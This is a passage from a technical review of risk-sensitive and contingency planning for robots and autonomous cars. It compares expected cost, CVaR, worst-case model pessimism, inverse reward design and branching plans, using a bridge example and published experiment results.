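Chowdhury and colleagues compared the average over sampled futures with CVaR at 0.25, which with eight futures is the average of the worst two. Both planners used fixed plans and the learned time-to-goal cost. Over nine tasks, the success rate was 60.0% with the average and 58.1% with CVaR. CVaR did slightly better on the thin-ice and cracked-floor tasks and worse on the other seven. The largest drop, from 44.5% to 36.0%, was on the task where the pusher can fall into a pit.

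The true gap may be larger, because the 60.0% seems to include some results for 32 futures, and the corrected figure for eight is 63.9%. But CVaR's success rates on the two arm tasks, 78.0% and 63.0%, are close to those from averaging over 32 futures and well below those from averaging over eight. Both planners may therefore have used 32, in which case the original comparison is fair. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that CVaR improves overall success once the planner samples the falls and penalizes them properly.

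CVaR did help on the ice task when the cost function was poor. In another test, the researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator, let the plans branch on later observations, and scored futures by squared distance to the goal, which penalizes a fall near the goal only lightly. The agent fell through the ice in 17.0% of episodes with the average and 4.0% with CVaR. But on the task with a locked door, where nothing is irreversible, CVaR reduced success from 87.5% to 55.0% because it gave extra weight to every unlucky future, including harmless ones. Planning with expected time to the goal led to 100% success on the ice and 87.0% at the door.

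### When the model itself is in doubt

A 2% risk of a fall can come from chance or from uncertainty about the bridge. The bridge might fail at random in 2% of crossings. Or the planner might be 80% sure that it fails in 0.1% of crossings and 20% sure that it fails in 9.6%, which also averages 2%. The expected cost of one trip is 29.8 in both cases. Over a thousand trips, though, the robot should expect about 20 falls in the first case, and either about one or about 96 in the second. In the second case, it can also learn from experience which failure rate is right.

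A planner can be cautious about its model without being cautious about chance. It averages the costs within each plausible model and then takes the worst of those averages:

$$J(u) = \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_m[C],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of plausible models. The two models give the bridge expected costs of 10.99 and about 105, so this planner takes the detour. If every plausible model put the risk at 0.1%, it would cross. A planner that considered the worst possible outcome would refuse any bridge that could ever fail.

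To estimate this score, the planner has to use a single model throughout each rollout and average each model's rollouts separately. The maximum is also sensitive to noise. Suppose five models all give the bridge a 0.1% risk, and the planner draws 20 rollouts from each. There is a 9.5% chance that at least one model's sample includes a fall. That model's average is then at least 59.5, and the robot takes an unnecessary detour.

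Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each model in a large class and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The agent collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. A higher $\beta$ adds less probable models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

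With $\beta = 0.75$ in the bridge example, the set contains only the safe model, so the agent crosses. With $\beta = 0.9$, it contains both models, so the agent takes the detour. Nine safe crossings would raise the safe model's probability to about 0.91, which is enough to remove the dangerous model from the set. But the agent won't make those crossings itself, so a purely pessimistic agent could keep taking the detour forever even if the bridge is safe.

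Cohen and Hutter solve this by letting the agent defer to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. Its performance also comes to match or exceed the mentor's, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. The designers don't have to list the dangerous events in advance. However, the guarantees assume that the agent has a suitable class of models, and the agent needs far more computation than any real planner has.

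The planner may also be unsure how bad an outcome is. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. Their method assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ gives the weights in the written reward and $w$ those in the true one, the probability of writing $\tilde{w}$ is

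$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^\top \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}]\big),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of trajectory $\xi$, and the expectation is over the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in the original setting. In this formula, $\beta$ describes how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true weights, from which the planner draws samples $w_i$. It chooses the trajectory whose worst reward over the samples is highest:

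$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a world of grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Because the original world had no lava, the written reward gives no evidence of how bad lava is. Some of the sampled rewards penalize lava heavily, and the robot goes around it. A robot that followed the written reward literally could walk straight through the lava.

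The same approach would help at the bridge if the designer had never seen a robot fall. If the planner samples costs of 12, 200 and 1,000 for a fall, the bridge's expected costs are 10.04, 13.8 and 29.8. The robot takes the detour because the worst of these is 29.8, though their average of 17.9 would lead to the same choice. Taking the minimum over rewards makes sense only if the samples share a scale and zero point. Otherwise, a sample that gives everything a low reward will always set the score. The method would also keep the robot away from a new surface that was harmless or even useful.

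Nie and colleagues try another way to limit overcaution when training a driving planner against deliberately hostile traffic. They compare the planner with a fixed reference planner under the same attack and give extra weight to cases where it does much worse than the reference. If an attack causes a crash that neither planner could avoid, the planner being trained gains little by becoming more cautious.

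### The case for expected cost

If a planner makes many similar decisions, choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost each time gives the lowest total cost in the long run. Expected cost is also easier to estimate than a tail average, and using it doesn't cause the robot to change its plan at the river. Chowdhury and colleagues make a version of this argument for irreversible failures. In their cost function, a fall adds a penalty for all the time left in the episode, and the average weights each fall by how often it happens. They conclude that the planner needs no separate risk parameter.

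The argument depends on the cost function assigning the right cost to a fall. If it assigns only 12, no rule that scores the bridge by its cost will reject it, since even the worst case has a lower cost than the detour. If it assigns 200 when the true loss is 1,000, a planner using expected cost takes the bridge, while one using CVaR at 0.05 takes the detour. Tail rules can therefore partly compensate when the cost of a fall is set too low. But with the cost corrected, the expected-cost planner also takes the detour, and it can still use a bridge that fails once in 1,000 crossings, which CVaR would reject.

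Even penalizing a fall for the rest of the episode may be too little. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tasks, that penalty is at most about 50 blocks of actions, regardless of the robot's value or whether someone might be standing underneath. A designer who thinks a sure loss of 1,000 is more than a hundred times as bad as a loss of 10 can increase the penalty for the larger loss and still average over the sampled futures.

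Scoring each trip separately can still miss a loss that many robots share. If a thousand robots rely on the same belief about the same hidden fault, there is a 98% chance that none of them falls and a 2% chance that they all do. The expected number of falls is twenty, the same as if each robot had an independent 2% risk. An owner who could replace twenty robots but not a thousand has to account for the added harm of losing the whole fleet, which no score calculated one trip at a time includes.

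## Should a plan branch on what will be observed later?

A planner that scores only fixed sequences of actions cannot find a plan that responds to what the robot sees on the way, whatever rule it uses to combine costs. In the bridge example, the best fixed sequence is the detour, which has a cost of 15. Suppose the robot can also inspect the bridge from the junction at a cost of 1, and the inspection always shows whether the bridge has failed.

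| Plan | Cost if intact (98%) | Cost if failed (2%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 1,000 | 29.8 |
| Detour | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Inspect, then cross regardless | 11 | 1,001 | 30.8 |
| Inspect, then detour regardless | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Inspect, then cross if intact, otherwise detour | 11 | 16 | 11.1 |

The last plan is the cheapest:

$$1 + 0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 15 = 11.1.$$

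The plan that starts with an inspection is the only one whose second action depends on the result of the first. The others are fixed sequences. In a fixed sequence, inspecting adds 1 to the cost and changes nothing else, so a planner that considers only fixed sequences never chooses to inspect, however many futures it samples. Replanning doesn't help, because the planner would use an inspection result if the robot happened to have one, but it never sends the robot to get one.

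In decision theory, the value of information is the highest cost worth accepting to make an observation. If the robot could learn the bridge's condition for free, its expected cost would fall from 15 to 10.1, so the information is worth up to 4.9. An inspection costing 1 is worthwhile if the chance of failure is between about 0.1% and 80%. Below that range, crossing at once has a lower expected cost, and above it the robot would nearly always take the detour anyway. Even the error-prone camera from the earlier example would lower the expected cost from 15 to 13.3, including the cost of 1 for using it.

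Too much caution can remove the benefit of inspecting first. A planner that judges plans by their worst outcome scores the inspection plan at 16 and the detour at 15, so it takes the detour without inspecting. A planner that uses CVaR at 0.05 scores the inspection plan at 13 and chooses it.

### Shared first actions, separate continuations

A contingency plan has shared first actions, followed by separate continuations for futures that later observations can tell apart. For a car that is unsure what another driver intends, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, write the cost of such a plan as

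$$J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\, J_{\text{conting}}(\tau_{t_b:T}, \lambda).$$

Here $\tau$ is the car's planned trajectory, $t_b$ is the time at which the plan branches, and $p(\lambda)$ is the probability that the other driver has intention $\lambda$. In the paper's example, an oncoming driver may give way or turn left across the car's path. With a single trajectory, the car has to brake to be safe in both cases. With a contingency plan, the car can keep moving while it is still able to stop, then brake or continue depending on what the other driver does.

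Until the plan branches, its actions must be the same in every future, because the car has not yet observed anything that distinguishes those futures. Control engineers call this requirement non-anticipativity.

### Planning separately for each future

A planner that drops this requirement makes the opposite error of assuming information it won't have. Hindsight optimization does this when it solves each sampled scenario separately and averages the results. QMDP, a 1995 approximation for partially observable problems, similarly scores each first action as though everything hidden will become visible immediately afterwards. Researchers who write card-playing programs call this error strategy fusion, because the program combines the best strategies for different hidden hands into one that no player could follow without seeing those hands.

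QMDP seems to work at the bridge when the robot can only cross, detour or inspect. It scores crossing at 29.8, the detour at 15 and the inspection at 11.1, so it chooses the inspection. It fails if the robot can also wait at the junction at a cost of 0.5. QMDP assumes that the bridge's condition will be visible after the wait, so it scores waiting at $0.5 + 10.1 = 10.6$. The robot waits and learns nothing, so the scores stay the same and it waits again.

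The true cost of the best contingency plan lies between the two errors. Let $u$ be a whole sequence of actions, $a$ the shared first actions, $o$ what the robot observes after them, and $v$ the continuation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{u} C\Big] \;\le\; \min_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{v}\, \mathbb{E}[C \mid o]\Big] \;\le\; \min_{u}\, \mathbb{E}[C].$$

For the bridge with an inspection, the three values are 10.1, 11.1 and 15. The planner chooses after seeing everything on the left-hand side, and before seeing anything on the right-hand side.

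CoLaP, the planner from Chowdhury and colleagues, approximates the middle expression. Each candidate consists of a main plan and an alternative. After one or two blocks of actions, the planner sorts its $K$ sampled futures into two groups according to how similar their predicted images are. Each group then keeps the main plan or switches to the alternative, whichever has the lower total cost:

$$V_b = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{2} \min\Big\{ \sum_{k \in \mathcal{G}_j} J^{(k)}(\text{main}),\; \sum_{k \in \mathcal{G}_j} J^{(k)}(\text{alternative}) \Big\}.$$

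If every future were its own group, the planner could choose a different continuation for each one, as in hindsight optimization. Grouping makes futures that look alike share a continuation. The agent carries out only the first two blocks of the main plan before planning again, so it never executes the alternative directly. The planner includes the alternative so that a first step that gathers information gets credit for what it makes possible later.

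The grouping is only a partial safeguard, because the method looks for two groups even when the futures differ only by random noise. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that, with a finite number of futures, noise alone can make branching appear to lower the cost.

### Information has to come first

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove when branching can help. Let $S_j(c)$ be the total cost of group $j$ under continuation $c$. A branching plan can choose $c$ separately for each group, so its cost is never higher than that of a plan with one continuation for both:

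$$\min_c S_1(c) + \min_c S_2(c) \;\le\; \min_c\, \big[S_1(c) + S_2(c)\big].$$

The two sides are equal if the same continuation is best for both groups. This happens when a hazard gives no warning. Suppose that, by the time the plan branches, every future has either failed for good or reached the same safe state. The failed futures cost the same whatever the plan does next, so they don't affect the choice. The safe ones all have the same best continuation, so branching gains nothing with a perfect sampler, an exact cost and unlimited samples.

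Branching helps only if the agent observes something before the irreversible outcome and that observation changes what it should do next. A robot that learns the bridge's condition only by falling can no longer act on it. If the deck creaked under its first step and the robot could still step back, a plan with a branch for the creak would be worth having.

In the researchers' own example, a wrong guess can be undone. An agent can reach its goal through either of two doors in 10 blocks of actions, but one door, chosen at random, is locked. If the agent tries the locked door first, it needs 8 more blocks to reach the other, so guessing takes 14 blocks on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 blocks, so looking first takes 12.

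They tested branching on a simulated version of this problem and on four tasks with irreversible hazards. The table gives success rates.

| Test | Without branching | With branching |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, true simulator | 59.0% | 87.0% |
| Locked door, learned model | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Four hazard tasks, eight sampled futures | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| Four hazard tasks, 32 sampled futures | 80.0% | 87.9% |
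| Four hazard tasks, one predicted future | 67.9% | 70.1% |

With the true simulator, the branching planner visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes, and the fixed planner never did. This is good evidence that branching makes a planner look before it acts. Less than half the improvement remained with the learned model, which fits the researchers' warning that branching depends on the quality of the sampled futures. The comparison in the second row may also be uneven, since the 59.0% seems to come from results for 32 futures and the 71.0% from results for eight. With a different learned model, the full method succeeded in only 56.0% of episodes, about as often as the planners that guessed.

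On the individual hazard tasks, branching raised success by 1 to 4 points with eight futures. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the small gain to the lack of warning before a fall. Even this gain may have little to do with observations. In the last row, the planner has only one predicted future, so there is nothing to tell apart, and it scores each opening by the better of two continuations. Success still rose by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the 2.5 with eight futures, probably because searching over two continuations makes the search more reliable. That might also explain the larger gains with 32 futures, which reached 17 points on one task and which the theorem would not predict.

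### The freezing robot

Drivers usually get some warning of what others will do, and planners for self-driving cars have used contingency plans for years. One reason is the "freezing robot" problem. A planner that is limited to a single trajectory that is safe whatever anyone else does may find none in a crowd, so the robot stops.

Suppose twenty people are standing along a street and each has a 5% chance of stepping out. A fixed plan for the whole street has to be safe whichever of them steps out, so it can't take the car past the first person. Replanning a moment later doesn't help, because the same people are still there. A contingency plan can brake in response to what the car observes, so it only has to keep the car able to stop for anyone who does step out.

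Phiquepal and Toussaint simulated this kind of street. Their planner builds a tree of trajectories that share the first second and then split, with one branch for each pedestrian who might be the nearest to cross and one for an empty road. Every branch must meet its safety constraints, however improbable it is, but the planner weights the penalties for speed and acceleration by the branch's probability. With three pedestrians who each have a 15% chance of crossing, the road stays clear 61% of the time, so the car brakes gently at first but can still stop for any of them.

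The researchers compared the tree with a planner that prepares to stop for the nearest pedestrian who might cross. They call this worst-case planning, but it is also the best a fixed plan can do here, because a single trajectory that satisfies every safety constraint has to stop for that pedestrian. A third planner knew in advance who would cross. Each result comes from 30 minutes of simulated driving, and lower costs are better.

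| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Fixed plan | Tree | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 65.9 | 30.8 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 25% | 89.8 | 73.5 | 68.3 |
| 80 | 1% | 93.5 | 46.5 | 18.7 |
| 80 | 5% | 103.1 | 66.4 | 48.3 |
| 80 | 25% | 127.6 | 115.7 | 115.2 |

The tree helps most when crossings are rare. In the first row it also raised the average speed from 7.8 to 10.7 metres per second. When there are many pedestrians and a quarter of them cross, the car usually has to stop anyway, so even full knowledge of who will cross saves little. Unlike the ice and pit experiments, this one includes events with a probability of 1%. The planner can't miss them by chance because it lists every possibility instead of sampling, but it relies on a simulated perception system to supply the list and the probabilities.

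A second test involved obstacles that might be false detections, which are common with radar. When 90% of detections were false, the tree's average cost was 0.56, compared with 0.95 for a planner that treated every detection as real and 0.35 for one given the information about which were real.

*LookOut*, a 2021 paper by Cui, Casas and colleagues at Uber's self-driving group, used sampling to predict a set of possible futures for the whole traffic scene. Its planner considered about 240 short first actions, each with about 260 possible continuations. Each first action's score was its worst cost over all the futures plus the probability-weighted cost of the best continuation for each future. In simulation, the car collided in 7.93% of runs and travelled 62.7 metres per run. With the same predictions, a planner that minimised the expected cost of a single trajectory collided in 12.80% of runs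 and travelled 55.9 metres per run.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because both planners used cost weights that earlier researchers had learned for the single-trajectory planner. But the test was small. The rates correspond to 13 and 21 collisions in 164 simulations, and the difference could be partly due to chance.

### When will the car know?

Both of these planners assume that the car will know which future it is in once the shared part of the plan ends. QMDP makes the same assumption a second or so earlier, and both versions can be wrong in the same way. If the other driver's intention is still unclear when the plan branches, the plan depends on a choice that the car can't yet make.

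Mustafa and colleagues tested different branching times for a five-second plan at a simulated T-junction. A plan that branches only at the end is a fixed plan. Branching earlier let the car drive faster but raised the highest risk it took. With branching times of two seconds or less, the planner sometimes could not find a trajectory within its risk limit and used the least risky one available.

The main comparison used 2.4 seconds and covered 100 runs with two other vehicles. The planner also updates its belief about each driver's intention as it observes the vehicle's motion.

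| Planner | Distance covered | Closest approach | Largest acceleration | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | 91.3 m | 1.58 m | 2.93 m/s² | None |
| Contingency plan, no belief updates | 85.6 m | 1.94 m | 2.98 m/s² | None |
| One trajectory, safe for all intentions | 83.2 m | 2.08 m | 1.24 m/s² | None |
| One trajectory, most likely intentions only | 96.6 m | 1.06 m | 1.42 m/s² | Some |

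The contingency planner made more progress than the cautious fixed plan by delaying the decision to brake, but it came closer to the other vehicles and sometimes had to brake harder. The planner that considered only the most likely intentions made the most progress, but it was the only one that collided.

In a separate overtaking test with 30 starting positions, the contingency planner finished the manoeuvre in 3.84 seconds on average. The cautious fixed planner never completed it, because no single trajectory was safe against everything the other car might do. The planner that used only the most likely behaviour took 3.71 seconds but was again the only one with collisions.

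### Keeping the tree small

A full contingency plan soon becomes too large to compute. With $n$ obstacles that may or may not be real, there are $2^n$ combinations to plan for. A plan that branches three ways at each of ten steps has 59,049 endings.

Some futures can share a branch without any loss. In the pedestrian test, the car has to stop for the nearest person who crosses, whatever the people farther away do, so four pedestrians require five branches instead of sixteen. Phiquepal and Toussaint also tried trees with fewer branches. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre and a 1% chance of crossing, a two-branch tree achieved about 86% of the five-branch tree's saving and took 10 milliseconds to compute instead of 20.

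A robot arm that has to stack coloured blocks poses a harder version of the problem. Only one side of each block is coloured, and the robot doesn't know which, so a single look identifies the block with probability 1/6 and is otherwise inconclusive. A planner that assumed the most likely result of each look would never plan for finding the colour, so the tree has to include the less likely result. With two blocks there were 72 possible arrangements, and the plan contained 305 actions and took more than three and a half minutes to compute. With three blocks there were 1,296 arrangements, but planning took only 36 seconds because the researchers worked out how to identify a block once and reused that part of the plan for each block.

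When some branches are very unlikely, Phiquepal and Toussaint suggest planning in detail only for enough of the tree to cover a chosen share of the probability, and replanning if something else happens. In the bridge example, a target of 95% would remove the branch where the bridge fails. The plan would then be to cross at a cost of 10, and replanning after the fall would be too late. Ranking branches by probability times possible loss would be safer. It would keep the branch where the bridge fails, because that branch contributes 20 of the 29.8 in the expected cost of crossing.

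They also suggest building the tree from a fixed number of sampled possibilities, which limits the computation but can again leave out rare dangers. If the planner draws only eight samples of the bridge's condition, usually none will include a failure. It then scores crossing at 10 and inspecting first at 11, so the robot crosses without inspecting.

Cui and colleagues tried to make a small sample of futures cover the ones that matter. They trained their predictor to produce futures that call for different responses from the car, rewarding it for a larger average distance between the plans suited to each pair of futures. A separate network estimated the probability of each future so that the planner would not overreact to a rare one. Without the reward for different plans, the collision rate rose from 7.93% to 10.98%. But when they replaced the whole method with ordinary random sampling,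 the rate was 9.15%, which is only two more collisions than with the full method if there were 164 simulations. The argument for choosing futures this way is reasonable, but this experiment adds little support for it.

Another option is to plan no detailed continuation for a rare future but still require the shared first actions to be safe if it happens. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar requirement, although it also plans a continuation for every future. It predicts six possible futures, and the first part of the plan must be safe in all of them and last longer than the time between replanning steps. The objective it minimises after the branching point doesn't include the futures' probabilities, so a rare future influences the plan as much as a common one. This protects against neglecting rare futures but could make the car more cautious than necessary. The optimiser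 also starts from a probability-weighted average of the predicted routes, so it depends on its safety constraints to move the trajectory away from any obstacle between them.

The published tests provide more evidence about CogDrive's predictions than about its driving. Prediction and planning together take about 40 to 50 milliseconds, fast enough to replan ten times a second. Its driving was tested only in a case study at intersections, where the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not react, and the paper reports no collision rates. On a large set of recorded drives, CogDrive had a miss rate of 12%, compared with 12.6% for the best earlier methods in the comparison. A miss means that all six predictions ended more than two metres from the vehicle's true position, so the plan might have no branch for what that vehicle did.
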